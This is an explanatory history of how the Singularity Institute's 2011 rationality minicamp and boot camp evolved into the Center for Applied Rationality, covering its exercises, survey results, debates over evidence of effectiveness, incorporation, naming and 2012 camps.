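# How the Singularity Institute's rationality camps became the Center for Applied Rationality, 2011–2012

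## Why did an institute concerned with AI risk start teaching rationality?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit that Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded in Berkeley, California, in 2012 to teach people to think and act more rationally. It grew out of a one-week "minicamp" and a ten-week "boot camp", both residential courses held in the summer of 2011. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, organised both courses and covered most of the cost.

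Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. The institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, worked on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected that a capable enough AI could improve its own design and would then far surpass human intelligence, an event they called the "Singularity". If such a system's goals were bad for people, it might be impossible to correct them afterwards. The institute therefore wanted "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI whose goals are stable and good for humanity, to arrive before any other kind. One of its main research questions was how to build an AI that can keep rewriting its own source code without changing its overall goal.

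Yudkowsky's blogging connects the institute's work on AI risk to its rationality camps. In November 2006 he began writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose other main author was the economist Robin Hanson. In March 2009, according to the EA Forum's entry, he founded the community blog LessWrong and used his old posts as its first content. Those linked essays on reasoning, bias, probability and AI are known as the Sequences. LessWrong's stated purpose was to improve epistemic rationality (forming beliefs that are as accurate as the evidence allows) and instrumental rationality (choosing and carrying out actions that achieve one's goals).

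### Yudkowsky's argument of 2009

Within weeks of the launch, Yudkowsky was writing *The Craft and the Community* (2009), a series about how a community might turn rationality into a craft. He stated his own motive most directly near the end of March, in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009). He argued that some causes take more careful reasoning than usual to appreciate, even for a bystander who need only wish them well. Atheism was his obvious example. A less obvious one was marijuana legalisation, which he thought would fare better if people knew their own motives and paid more attention to uncomfortable facts. The Singularity Institute was the extreme case. "After years of bogging down", he wrote, he had thrown up his hands and taken on the job of creating rationalists.

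He did not expect to keep them all, and said that this was fine. He proposed a kind of pool. Each group would teach a little general reasoning, point its followers to shared material, and accept that some of the people it trained would leave to work for other groups, because it would gain some of theirs in return. Teachers would have to be able to stop talking about their own cause while they taught, "even though it is the best cause ever". A group that took recruits from the pool and never told them about other projects could be dropped from the shared material.

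This scheme is generous and reasonable for a whole movement, but it is harder for a single charity to use in setting a budget. A charity that funds training needs some idea of what share of the trainees will help with its own problem, and Yudkowsky offered no estimate.

In *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (12 March 2009), Yudkowsky had argued for teaching people to reason well in general instead of arguing them into a particular conclusion. His example was religion, which he compared to a dead canary in a coal mine, because removing the bird does not remove the gas. He asked what a teacher who could not mention or hint at religion would have to teach so that, five years later, more of the students would have lost their faith than in a control group. He thought nearly all of it would fit into one undergraduate course with no prerequisites. Yet some Nobel laureates had evidently not taken that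 course, and he named the chemist Richard Smalley and the game theorist Robert Aumann. He concluded that the "sanity waterline", his phrase for the general level of reasoning in a population, was very low even at the top of science.

Aumann proved a well-known theorem about how ideally rational people must come to agree, so ignorance of probability theory can hardly explain his religion. If he could know the theory that well and still keep a belief that Yudkowsky thought plainly false, a course in it might not help ordinary students much either, and they would need to learn something more like a habit.

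The next day, in *A Sense That More Is Possible* (2009), Yudkowsky described rationality as a trained habit and asked why there are schools of martial arts but no "rationality dojos". Most self-described rationalists struck him as ordinary people with one more hobby. They had picked up their skills alone and without drill, while even a first-dan black belt has had systematic training in hitting people. He gave several reasons for the lack of such schools. Few people believe rationality can be trained that way, rationalists work badly in groups, and it is hard to tell whether the training has worked, whereas a fighter knows when a punch has landed. He called this problem of measurement "the essential, blocking obstacle" to a school of thinking.

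Existing experiments on correcting biases usually had students practise for an hour and tested them two weeks later. For a serious attempt, he wanted a three-month summer programme in two versions, with half the entrants in each and a survey after five years.

### The Visiting Fellows

Before it taught rationality, the institute invited people to stay and work on projects. In 2009 its *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* offered a summer of projects in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fifteen LessWrong readers spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara, according to *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009), in which Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, opened a year-round version of the programme that December. Fellows stayed for between a week and three months, and the institute paid for their flights, room and board, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the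 Singularity Institute* (2010), the call for the next summer's applicants.

The work varied. Salamon's call listed research on decision theory, academic papers on AI risk, popular writing and videos, improvements to the LessWrong wiki, and a website that helped visitors put probabilities on future events. One fellow who came for a month in 2010 taught somebody to program in C, helped with a grant application and the institute's annual conference, and drafted a paper. Another, a software developer from Sweden, spent five weeks of his holiday there in 2009, then came back to look for a job in the area, partly so he could donate some of his pay.

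Salamon wanted capable people who seriously aspired to rationality and were already passionate about reducing existential risk. She explained why rationality mattered in the comments, where an eighteen-year-old who had dropped out of high school asked what skills to develop in order to be useful. She recommended working on rationality first, ahead of mathematics, programming or people skills. She wrote that anyone who hoped to help with existential risk had to be able to weigh confusing evidence fairly despite strong emotions, and then take the result seriously enough to act on it. She also warned that someone who thinks as badly as 95% of the population may do harm by acting on conclusions about such remote matters.

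Yudkowsky wanted better reasoners because other people could not see the case for worrying about AI. Salamon, by contrast, was talking to people who already saw it, and she thought they needed training before they could do any good. A camp could serve either purpose, but each called for different students, and the institute did not distinguish between the purposes when it advertised its camps.

By early 2011 Jasen Murray was running the fellowship. That February Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed him and others at the institute, and Karnofsky's notes (2011) describe its other work. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books. Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to place the group's ideas in academic journals. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, was planning a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of muddled research literatures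 such as the one on nutrition, partly to demonstrate that there is such a thing as "skill at making sense of the world". So the institute was already putting a good deal of its effort into reasoning in general before it held any camps.

According to the notes, the institute spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, about half of it from the investor Peter Thiel. The fellowship cost about $15,000 a month, which over a full year would be more than a third of the institute's spending. Staff told Karnofsky that the fellowship had "almost paid for itself" in donations. When he asked whether more funding would let them expand, they said they had no immediate plans for it. They were still laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI project that might one day cost several million dollars a year, once they had the right team, and they thought they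 were short of people rather than money.

In a comment on the notes, Murray added that the fellowship in its current form would end in late March and that a "Rationality Bootcamp" would follow in June, but he gave no reason. The public announcement, *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011), explains in a sentence or two that the institute had learned a lot from the fellowship and was going to "try something different".

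There are other hints of dissatisfaction. The institute had hoped fellows would advance its planned papers, but these came slowly or very late. A former fellow, commenting on the boot camp announcement, thought that most fellows had been students or unemployed, and passed on a friend's impression that those outside the summer sessions were not very practical. This evidence is thin and second-hand, but it fits with the kind of applicant the boot camp asked for, which included people who had "demonstrated high productivity".

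### What had to be true for the camps to help

The institute openly said it was paying for the minicamp to raise the odds that a Singularity would turn out well. For that, it said, it needed "more rational, effective people" who could train to do the research, fund it, or use their influence. It cited the fellowship as a sign that such stays could be fruitful. The boot camp announcement mentioned neither AI nor existential risk, though the application form asked whether candidates had read Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on what goals to give a superhuman AI.

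Spending money on the camps would reduce the risk from AI only if the camps made people more rational, those people came to see AI risk as important, and they then did something about it.

In early 2011 the institute had almost no evidence about whether a camp could make people more rational. It came close to admitting this in the boot camp announcement, which promised to "begin the tradition of evidence-based rationality training" with A/B tests, in which different participants get different training and the organisers compare the results. Yudkowsky had called measurement the blocking obstacle two years earlier. One reader asked how the tests could work with so few students. Another pointed to American school reform, where standardised tests had become the goal without measuring what anyone cared about in mathematics, and thought rationality would be harder to test than mathematics. The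 institute did have testimony. Salamon wrote that among this crowd "it felt like I was learning to think", and she reported that many fellows had learned more there than in any other period of their lives. Such reports are some evidence, but they come from people who chose to go and who liked the company, and there was no comparison group.

Karnofsky raised a related doubt with the staff in the interview. He argued that if the institute had people with rare general rationality, they should have achievements that outsiders could recognise, and he saw few. The staff replied that they had changed direction often and were working on it.

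The fellowship offers almost no evidence on whether better reasoning led people to care about AI risk, because Salamon had picked people who already cared. LessWrong is better evidence. It drew in readers who came for the essays on reasoning and stayed for the worry about AI, and people at the institute later credited it with finding capable supporters whom their writing on AI alone had not reached in sufficient numbers. But the Sequences also contain a long argument about AI risk, so readers who were persuaded may have learned to reason better or may just have read the argument. A clean test, as Yudkowsky's own thought experiment about religion shows, would be to teach reasoning without ever mentioning AI and look at the students' opinions years later. The minicamp could not be that test, because it advertised the reduction of existential risk. People might also have come to care out of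 loyalty to the group, which would look the same from outside as a conclusion reached by careful thought. The commenter who worried about standardised tests, though otherwise delighted with the boot camp, remarked that ten weeks of intense socialising among people concerned about existential risk was "more than enough to create long-term loyalty to the cause".

The assumption that people would act had the most evidence behind it. The staff estimated that donations had nearly covered the cost of the fellowship, and at least one fellow had moved across the world. This shows that people who already care will often act when they have a house to stay in and colleagues to work with, but it doesn't show that someone persuaded at a camp would do the same. When a reader commented on *A Sense That More Is Possible* that most people know plenty of ways to improve their lives but don't carry them out,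 Yudkowsky agreed that an art of overcoming this ought to exist, but said that he had neither created nor learned it.

Not everyone who took the risk seriously supported the institute. GiveWell (2010) had already said that AI carried enormous risks but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. In the interview, Karnofsky still held much the same position, accepting many of the premises but doubting both the team and the approach. The staff responded with the example of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They said he had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, found none, and become a donor.

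## What happened at the 2011 minicamp and boot camp, and did they work?

The institute planned the ten-week boot camp first and added the one-week minicamp later. When Jasen Murray announced the boot camp in March 2011, many readers replied that they could not leave their jobs for that long. The house the institute had rented turned out to come with a free week at the start, and Anna Salamon decided to use that week for a shorter course. She announced the minicamp on 24 April, in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, less than five weeks before it began.

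### The minicamp

The minicamp ran from 28 May to 4 June in Berkeley. Salamon taught it with Divia Melwani and Luke Muehlhauser, a prolific LessWrong writer who was then a Visiting Fellow. The institute paid for room, board and tuition, offered a few people help with flights, and expected everyone to have read at least twenty posts from the Sequences. It received 112 applications for just over twenty places (Salamon later put the number admitted at 25). The participants were therefore hand-picked and already liked this kind of material.

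The week had two halves, epistemic rationality and social effectiveness. Muehlhauser planned five three-hour sessions for the social half, on body language, dressing well, social courage and why other people matter so much to one's goals. He promised not to repeat the popular claim that words carry only 7% of what a speaker communicates, which rests on a misreading of two 1967 studies.

In the other half, Salamon taught people to notice when they had stopped thinking about a question and were doing something that only resembled thinking. One of her drills was to take a claim and ask what the world would look like if the claim were true, what it would look like if the claim were false, and what it does look like. Participants also practised Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown number from numbers one can guess.

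Many participants liked an exercise on the value of information, which taught them to calculate how much it is worth to find something out before making a decision. This value is the difference between the expected result of deciding after finding out and the expected result of deciding now.

In an invented example, a commuter knows of a second route to work. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it is five minutes faster than her usual one and an 80% chance that it is five minutes slower. If she had to choose for good today, she should keep to her usual route. But she could try the other one once, which would take three extra minutes on average (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5), and switch only if it was faster. Her expected saving is one minute per later trip (0.2 × 5), or 200 minutes over 200 trips. The experiment is well worth three minutes, even though the new route will probably be slower. It would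 not be worth it if she were moving house after two more trips. The exercise trained people to ask how big a loss is, how long it lasts and how often it happens.

The minicamp had existential risk in its title, but the instructors seem to have spent little time on it. Brandon Reinhart, a game developer at Valve who attended, thought they went almost too light on the subject. He remembered very few participants who were strongly worried about such risks, many who were sceptical, and several who were curious after reading Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fiction. Reinhart had suspected the institute was a little like a religion, but he left with a much higher opinion of it, partly, he said, because he had met Salamon, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. This is one man's account, but it suggests a camp could win support for the institute without much argument about AI.

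### The boot camp

Murray's plan in *Rationality Boot Camp* was far more demanding. Six days a week, participants would meditate, cook and eat, attend lectures, do exercises alone and in groups, and train physically together. They would change games every few days to get used to novelty. They would learn to draw, both to notice details they had previously missed and to see that an apparently mysterious talent can be learned. They would also practise "rejection therapy", making requests they expected people to refuse. At the end, some of them would go to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert.

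One reader calculated that a ten-week camp keeping the hours of army basic training would run for 660 hours. A standard college course has 42 hours of class time, so Murray would have to fill the equivalent of a course and a half every week. The reader advised running a one-week course first to find the problems. The institute did run a one-week minicamp first, but it ended on a Saturday and the boot camp's classes began the following Wednesday, which left almost no time to learn from it.

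The same reader asked why Murray had chosen soldiers as his model, when monks do most of the things on his list and more obviously train the mind. The reader also asked whether Murray meant to bond participants through shared suffering, as armies do with recruits. A former Visiting Fellow who had talked to Murray about his plans replied that this took the name too literally, and that the course would not set out to cause suffering. But people who do hard things have to put up with fear, frustration and disapproval, and he thought learning to withstand them mattered more than the reader thought.

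Other readers were more worried about consent. One, who made a point of never feeling obliged to do anything they hadn't specifically agreed to, asked whether they would be sent home for this. The organisers had not worked out an answer, but suggested describing the activities to serious candidates in as much detail as possible and giving each person a fixed number of "outs", each of which would let them skip one activity. This might work for ordinary reluctance, but it is a bad rule for anything that could do harm, since someone who has used up their outs may still have a good reason to refuse. Another reader asked how the staff would recognise when an exercise had become too much for someone.

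Issa Rice's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates the boot camp from mid-June to August, though classes had started by 8 June. Yudkowsky later said it lasted nine weeks. John Faben, who lived in the house with ten other participants, described the opening sessions in a blog post, *The first four days* (2011).

Murray began with an hour's talk on meditation, and the group then practised noting their breath, physical sensations, thoughts and emotions. They were to meditate for half an hour a day throughout the course. The next topic was nonviolent communication, a method in which people describe what they observe and feel without passing judgement. Faben thought the presenter made very strong claims for it, and he found on Wikipedia that few published studies supported them. The organisers scheduled another week of it, which was an odd choice given that they had promised evidence-based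 training.

For rejection therapy, Faben asked several people to swap T-shirts with him and went into at least three ice cream shops to ask for free ice cream. He found it easy and fun, although he was normally so shy about bothering people that he had recently avoided asking a pharmacist about mosquito bites. He therefore doubted that the game trained what it was meant to. Some of the others had asked strangers in the street for money, which Faben disliked because he did not want strangers to ask him for money.

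Salamon's first session used cards with obscure trivia questions, such as the year a woman first orbited the Earth. In the "updating game", everyone guessed privately, shared their guesses and reasons, guessed again and then looked up the answer. Faben felt he had moved too little towards the others' guesses, and thought other people had found the opposite. Nobody could check, because the group had not kept proper records, although this was about the easiest exercise in the programme to measure. It only required comparing the errors of the first guesses with those of the second.

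In the other game, people paired up, and each made a guess and defended it in a heated debate to learn what rationalising feels like. Salamon called it the "changing course mid-stream" game, and she also wanted people to practise changing their minds after arguing for a position. Faben and his partner couldn't do it, because neither could pretend to care about a fact they could look up in seconds. However, he thought he had since caught himself rationalising about other things.

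Faben got more out of Salamon's second session, which separated the reasons for a belief from its justifications. A reason is whatever led you to the belief, and a justification is a case you put together afterwards. His example was his belief that his text was in Arial. His reasons were that he had heard people call similar letters Arial, and that he remembered disliking the previous font and clicking a button to change it. He found the exercise illuminating, and harder with beliefs he held deeply.

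Andrew Critch taught a session on making yourself desire the things you think you should want, the way you desire the ice cream in front of you. Faben found this plausible but had not yet tried it. Reinhart had learned a version from Critch at the minicamp and tried it because he wanted to enjoy practising the guitar. He played music he liked beforehand, put favourite objects around the room, and allowed himself a beer after three hours in a row. Within a year he had practised for 415 hours.

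Faben wrote that his first days were great fun and the people bright and interesting, but he doubted that he would learn much from the lessons. In the comments, Salamon advised him to try each exercise wholeheartedly and judge it afterwards, since it is hard to change how you think while wondering whether you look silly. She also said that rationality is in some ways easier to learn than to teach, so if the boot camp worked, it would be because participants actively shaped it for themselves.

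This is sensible advice for a student, but it makes the course harder to test. When a student fails to improve, the teacher can always suspect that he did not throw himself into it, and those who do have the most reason to believe that it worked. Three days was also too short for Faben to judge the whole course.

The A/B tests should have got around such problems. But if eleven people are split into two groups that do different exercises, an ordinary statistical test will reliably detect a difference only if it is enormous, nearly two standard deviations. The organisers had also promised to write a detailed curriculum and a postmortem, and expected to publish most or all of it. The institute does not appear to have published the postmortem or any A/B results. The remaining evidence is mostly testimony. One participant reported a year later that he had founded and closed a start-up with others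 from the boot camp, which took a couple of months and less than $100, and had then found something close to his dream job, working on the computer game *SimCity*. He still used meditation, value-of-information calculations and rejection therapy, the exercise that Faben had doubted. He also said that he had been doing well in many ways before the boot camp.

### The exit survey and the word "success"

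The institute collected more evidence on the minicamp. On the last day, participants filled in an anonymous survey with ratings from zero to ten. In the instructions, the institute asked them to be honest, because accurate answers would help the organisers more than positive ones.

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you came? | 10 | 9.3 |
| Will your life go significantly differently? | 7.5 | 6.9 |
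| Has your epistemic rationality improved? | 7 | 6.9 |
| Are you more motivated to learn epistemic rationality? | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Are you more skilled at modifying your emotions and dispositions? | 7 | 6.3 |
| Are you more motivated to modify them? | 9 | 8.3 |
| Have you gained social skills? | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Are you more motivated to gain social skills? | 8 | 7.7 |

Participants clearly enjoyed themselves. For each of the three kinds of skill, they rated their gain in motivation higher than their gain in ability, as one would expect after an inspiring week.

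The ratings are very weak evidence of whether anyone reasoned better. Nobody had tested the participants' reasoning at the start, so they had to compare it with their memory of how they used to reason. A person who has just learned to spot rationalisation may decide that they used to be much worse. One reader complained that the median on such scales is almost always around 7, whatever the subject. In reply, one of the organisers admitted that the ratings at their weekly sessions hardly changed, however much or little people visibly enjoyed the session. Another reader said that epistemic rationality should be measured before and after, and that a group of rationalists ought to know this.

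The organisers had already called the minicamp a success by then. Shortly after it ended, the institute published an enthusiastic report on its blog, and Silas Barta, a LessWrong reader, asked for evidence. He wanted to know which projects the participants had taken up, whether they were sticking to them, and how they did on tests of the skills they had learned. He asked again in August, when Yudkowsky listed the "well-received" minicamp among the reasons to fund a full-time job for Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser replied that the institute had collected a lot of data, but that people's lives take time to change and that writing up the results took staff hours he didn't have. Barta asked how the institute could already call the minicamp a success if it was too early to provide the evidence.

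Muehlhauser answered that he meant evidence "in the Bayesian sense, not the scientific sense". In that sense, an observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Participants' high ratings are evidence in this sense, but weak evidence. Suppose a camp has a 95% chance of getting such ratings if it improves people's thinking, and an 80% chance if it is only a wonderful week with likeable people. The ratings should then raise the odds that it improved their thinking by less than a fifth. Muehlhauser told Barta that his scepticism was warranted, since Barta had seen almost none of the evidence.

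Salamon did more to settle the matter when she posted most of the survey figures and explained what she had meant by "success". She meant something like a successful party or conference, which people were very glad to have attended and which influenced what they did for at least the next few weeks. She did not mean that the minicamp had definitely created great rationalists, which she said would be "a weird call from this data". This narrower claim is well supported, but it is much weaker than what readers had thought the institute was claiming.

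She also described a better test. The participants and a comparison group had filled in a long anonymous survey about income, happiness, anxiety and relationships, and both groups were to repeat it after a year. One reader asked how the institute had chosen the comparison group. He said that unless it had chosen at random from a larger pool of suitable candidates, better results for the participants might only show that the institute was good at picking people who were going to do well. Salamon agreed, and said the comparison group was made up of applicants who had passed the first round of selection but failed the last. The staff had discussed choosing at random, but for their first attempt they preferred to take the people they most wanted. They had noted which rejected applicants came closest to getting in, to see whether they resembled the participants or the rest of the comparison group.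 This is a good idea, because people just above and just below a cut-off should be much alike, but there can only have been a handful of them.

Muehlhauser's test of his fashion advice was better designed than anything the institute did to test its reasoning training. Participants sent him photographs of themselves from before and after, and he planned to ask strangers on the street which look they preferred, without telling them which photograph was taken first.

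### Participants' reports a year later

In spring 2012 the institute advertised its next minicamps with the exit survey and a page of testimonials, one of which recommended the camp to anyone "looking for superpowers". Some readers found this off-putting, and one promised to upvote any participant who criticised the camp, saying that such uniform praise suggested self-censorship. When another reader asked where to find the negative comments, Salamon published the survey answers about what had not worked well. People who had attended the year before also posted longer reports in the discussion.

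Many of these reports were specific. Reinhart had introduced meetings at Valve in which staff made predictions before launching a feature. Another participant had sold his company and joined a new one he found through a contact from the camp. A third, who had also taught a few sessions, said he had gone from five to ten hours of research a day and had won a $24,000 grant. A reader who knew one of the participants before and after the camp thought he had improved noticeably. This is slightly better evidence than a self-report, although knowing that his friend had attended may have influenced the reader's judgment. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of this such ambitious people would have done anyway. One participant had raised a similar doubt in the summer of 2011. He estimated his gains at seven good hours a week and $5,000 a year, but added that any week-long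 self-improvement retreat might have done as much for him.

The most useful report was mixed. The epistemic sessions had always seemed right to its author, but he was still working out how to turn them into good decisions. He could use the social training at once. People complimented him, and strangers smiled at him in the street. But he did not think a rationality organisation should specialise in teaching social skills. Another participant felt most of the value had come early in the week, before he reached the limit of what he could absorb without practice.

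This result was awkward for the institute. It had paid for the camp because it wanted people who could think well about a confusing and remote danger, but the training this participant could use immediately was in dress and posture.

Barta, meanwhile, had narrowed his question to whether there was any evidence he would be glad he went that a Christian retreat could not produce just as easily. Yudkowsky first answered that people would leave the minicamp able to explain the mathematics behind what they did. That would be a real difference, and a short written test could easily check it. One participant listed the ways his life had improved, then conceded that someone just back from such a retreat would give the same report in different words. Yudkowsky also mentioned that a former participant had volunteered to carry out the one-year follow-up and was now doing it. He considered this "pretty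 strong evidence of itself", since people almost never volunteer for things and then do them, but a reader pointed out that people who have just returned from a religious retreat often do.

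## How did the camps become a separate organisation?

The paperwork for a new organisation began while the boot camp was still running. CFAR's articles of incorporation, dated 18 July 2011, set up a California charity called the Feynman Foundation, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The Singularity Institute wrote in its *Strategic Plan* (2011), updated that August, that it wanted to "spin off rationality training to another organization" so that it could focus on Friendly AI research.

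The institute listed the separation among ways to improve its management, alongside publishing audited accounts and arranging lines of credit. It still wanted more critical thinkers, as recruits and donors, but wanted somebody else to run the courses. A person who joined the project in early 2012 later recalled the same plan, in which the new group would depend on the institute at first and become independent some months later. Somebody who replied had the impression that the plan had been less settled during the boot camp, partly because it wasn't yet clear whether the experiment would work.

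LessWrong readers gave further reasons for separating the camps in comments on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the post that announced the plan. One pointed out that donors expected their money to go to AI research and related work. He also thought that many atheists and sceptics who might like the training regarded the Singularity as a fringe belief, and would think less of the training for the connection. Another reader worried that the camps might, in the best case, grow into a self-supporting programme in every major city and take over the institute's attention. His concern about size was reasonable, since CFAR spent $644,478 in 2013, more than the roughly $500,000 a year that the whole institute had been spending in early 2011.

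A third reader asked why the institute was keeping the Singularity Summit, its annual conference, if it wanted to concentrate on research. A staff member replied that the institute might part with the Summit too at some point, but that separating the training came first. People at the institute generally agreed on separating the training and were still working out how to do it.

### The tax exemption and the names

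According to the *Timeline*, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, approved the foundation as a tax-exempt charity on 26 July 2011. That date is hard to believe, because it is only eight days after the date on the articles and such applications usually take months. It also conflicts with the July 2012 newsletter, in which the institute, later renamed MIRI, wrote that CFAR had "recently" received its exemption (MIRI, 2012).

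Both dates are probably right, but for different events. The *Timeline* also lists 26 July as the day the articles were approved, so this may be when the state accepted them and the charity began to exist. The IRS normally backdates a charity's exemption to the day it was formed if it applies within 27 months, so a letter sent in 2012 could give a 2011 date for the exemption.

Nobody seems to have used the name Feynman Foundation in public. By December 2011 the institute was calling the project "Rationality Org". Salamon promised to stop using that name after a LessWrong reader remarked that "Org" brought to mind the Sea Org, an order within Scientology. For a while the project was called both "Rationality Group" and the "Center for Modern Rationality", and the team consulted marketing firms about a better name. The institute announced the final name, the Center for Applied Rationality, on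 8 May in MIRI's *Progress Report, April 2012* (2012). The corporation legally changed its name on 10 July.

### The four founders and Yudkowsky

Anna Salamon had worked at the Singularity Institute since 2008. In 2011 she volunteered to find out how to help people think more clearly about AI risk, and that summer she taught at both camps. By early 2012 she was in charge of the curriculum, and new curriculum designers would report to her.

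Andrew Critch, a mathematician, also taught at both 2011 camps. On his page *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, he says his interest in rationality is largely professional, since as an academic he already went to conferences and seminars on how the mind works.

Julia Galef was a blogger and podcaster, and Michael Smith had a doctorate in mathematics education. Neither is among the named teachers of 2011, but by spring 2012 both were working on the minicamps for $3,000 a month, the same pay as Salamon. Galef presented the new centre to the public in a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit and served as its president until 2016. Smith became its chief financial officer. He later used the name Valentine, which is why EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists a Valentine Smith among the founders. ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality*, a summary of the charity's tax filings,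 lists earnings of $42,000 each for Salamon, Galef and Smith in 2013, and does not include Critch as an officer.

One commenter on *Why CFAR?*, the organisation's December 2013 fundraising post, criticised these backgrounds, saying that people who taught others to be rational, successful and altruistic should first have done well as scientists, inventors or entrepreneurs. Another replied that CFAR was more or less creating a new subject, so it wasn't clear what a track record in it would look like. That reply is fair for rationality training but less so for professional success, which CFAR also hoped to teach and which people can demonstrate in existing fields.

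Yudkowsky is not on Critch's list of founders or the EA Forum's, though he did a good deal of the work. At the 2011 minicamp he had told a participant that he was mainly a sounding board. Over the following months he designed exercises with Salamon, asked LessWrong for more, and answered readers' questions about the price of the camps. In July 2012 the institute announced that he was returning to AI research, starting with a series of articles on the unsolved problems of Friendly AI. He had put this research aside for a long time to help build the institute's community of supporters. His books on rationality were on hold until a professional author could take them over.

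### Building a curriculum

In an advertisement for curriculum designers that was still open in March 2012, the institute asked readers to imagine learning baseball by reading essays about technique. LessWrong had been teaching rationality in roughly this way, and the institute now wanted people to practise the skills with friends.

A footnote made the same point with algebra. Students spend a day on the rule that xᵃ · xᵇ = xᵃ⁺ᵇ and practise it until they can apply it while thinking about something harder. If everyone had learned algebra from essays alone, an ordinary student who worked through a standard textbook might beat the best algebraists in the world. The institute was looking for people to help write the first such textbook for rationality.

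It called each unit a "kata", after the set drills of the martial arts, and wanted it to fill 90 minutes. The designer would:

1. choose an important skill and work out what kind of thinking goes into it;
2. invent several exercises that make people think in that way;
3. write many instances of each exercise, and any background explanation;
4. find three things for people to do or watch for over the next week;
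5. turn all this into a presentation with illustrated booklets;
6. try it on a live audience new to the material, make large changes, and try it again.

The team had completed only one unit, on sunk costs, and was still testing it. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that can't be recovered. The fallacy is to let it influence a decision, for example by sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Participants read a short explanation and then did as many exercises as they could in three minutes. Each exercise was a short story, and they had to decide whether it contained a sunk cost and whether anyone was committing the fallacy. They then paired up for a "transfer step", looking for cases in their own past and probable future. The hardest part for the team was writing the stories. It needed about twenty that illustrated exactly the intended point, and found that people who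 could invent a good exercise often couldn't write such stories.

Readers soon found mistakes in the booklets. In one story, Sandra left a job in Los Angeles and moved to New York for her boyfriend. She is now bored with him and wonders whether to leave. According to the answer sheet, she is committing the sunk cost fallacy, but a reader pointed out that nothing in the story suggests she regards the move as a reason to stay. In another story, Ellery can eat slightly burnt soup or spend $12 to replace it. The $12 is not a sunk cost, because her choice affects how much money she will have afterwards.

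The team also asked outsiders for help. On 29 March 2012, the day Salamon advertised the new minicamps, Yudkowsky posted *Check Consequentialism*, a request for exercises that would train people to check their reasons for an action against its likely consequences. The organisers offered Exercise Prizes with these requests and paid out several.

### Should a test of rationality have come first?

A reader of the job advertisement asked Yudkowsky why he no longer thought that a way of testing rationality had to come before the exercises. The reader feared "epistemic viciousness", a philosopher's term for the bad habits of belief that develop in martial arts schools. Students there seldom find out whether a technique works in a real fight, so they rely on their teacher and tradition.

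Salamon replied that she wanted measures too. She and several boot camp participants had worked on some over the summer, and she was trying out a daily checklist for estimating her own habits and progress. But she didn't see how creating exercises made the lack of a measure any worse. A dance class had improved her dancing without anyone measuring it, and newcomers who tried the sunk-costs unit had begun noticing the fallacy in their own lives.

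The reader was not persuaded, objecting that martial arts masters and psychotherapy gurus could make the same claim, and that students who learn to look for "post-colonial alienation" or intelligent design will start noticing those as well. Another commenter thought sunk costs were different, because people can work out whether a given decision commits the fallacy. Teachers can therefore test whether students get better at spotting it, even if they don't know whether spotting it helps the students much.

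This seems right, and the mistakes in the booklets support it, since readers could correct the answers only because correct ones existed. The team could have given students ten new stories before the session and ten more a month later, straight away and at almost no cost. The repeated testing it described in the advertisement seems to have meant teaching the unit to new audiences and revising it. That is a good way to find out whether a lesson is clear and enjoyable, but it doesn't show whether anyone remembers it. A third commenter suggested that the first full-time employee should work on a better measure than intuition before writing more curriculum.

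### The 2012 minicamps

The institute ran three minicamps in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2012, on 11–13 May, 22–24 June and 21–28 July. The 2011 minicamp had been free, but the two short camps in 2012 cost $650 each and the long one cost $1,500. The fee covered tuition, meals and a bed in a shared room, and a few scholarships were available. One reader from abroad worked out that the fee and the flight would cost him two months' salary.

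Some readers suspected that the institute was raising money for itself. The organisers replied that the fees did not cover the costs. Retreat centres charged at least $90 per person per night for a bed and meals, and Yudkowsky later put the price at about $115 for the places they were considering. A three-day camp required four nights. Each camp also took about five full-time staff more than a month to prepare, and most of them were paid $3,000 a month.

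The table applies these figures to a camp of 25 people, the size of the 2011 minicamp. It assumes that an eight-day camp required nine nights, counted the same way.

| | Three-day camp | Eight-day camp |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $650 | $1,500 |
| Bed and meals per person | $360–460 | $810–1,035 |
| Left over per person | $190–290 | $465–690 |
| Left over from 25 people | $4,750–7,250 | $11,625–17,250 |
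| Five staff for one month | $15,000 | $15,000 |

On these figures, each short camp lost about $8,000 to $10,000, while the long one nearly broke even. The real results were probably worse, because the table leaves out scholarships, instructors' lodging and any preparation beyond a month. Staff pay was also low. A reader of the job advertisement thought that people with the listed skills could earn three to four times as much in the Bay Area, and the institute replied that it had no budget for more. So the organisers were right that the camps were not a fundraiser, at least not directly.

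### The randomised trial

In the July newsletter, the institute promised that CFAR would use randomised controlled trials to study how rationality training affects people's lives. The first trial was already under way. For the summer 2012 camps, the organisers chose among applicants at random, admitting 15 and using the other 17 as a control group. This was an improvement on 2011, when the staff had not chosen the comparison group at random.

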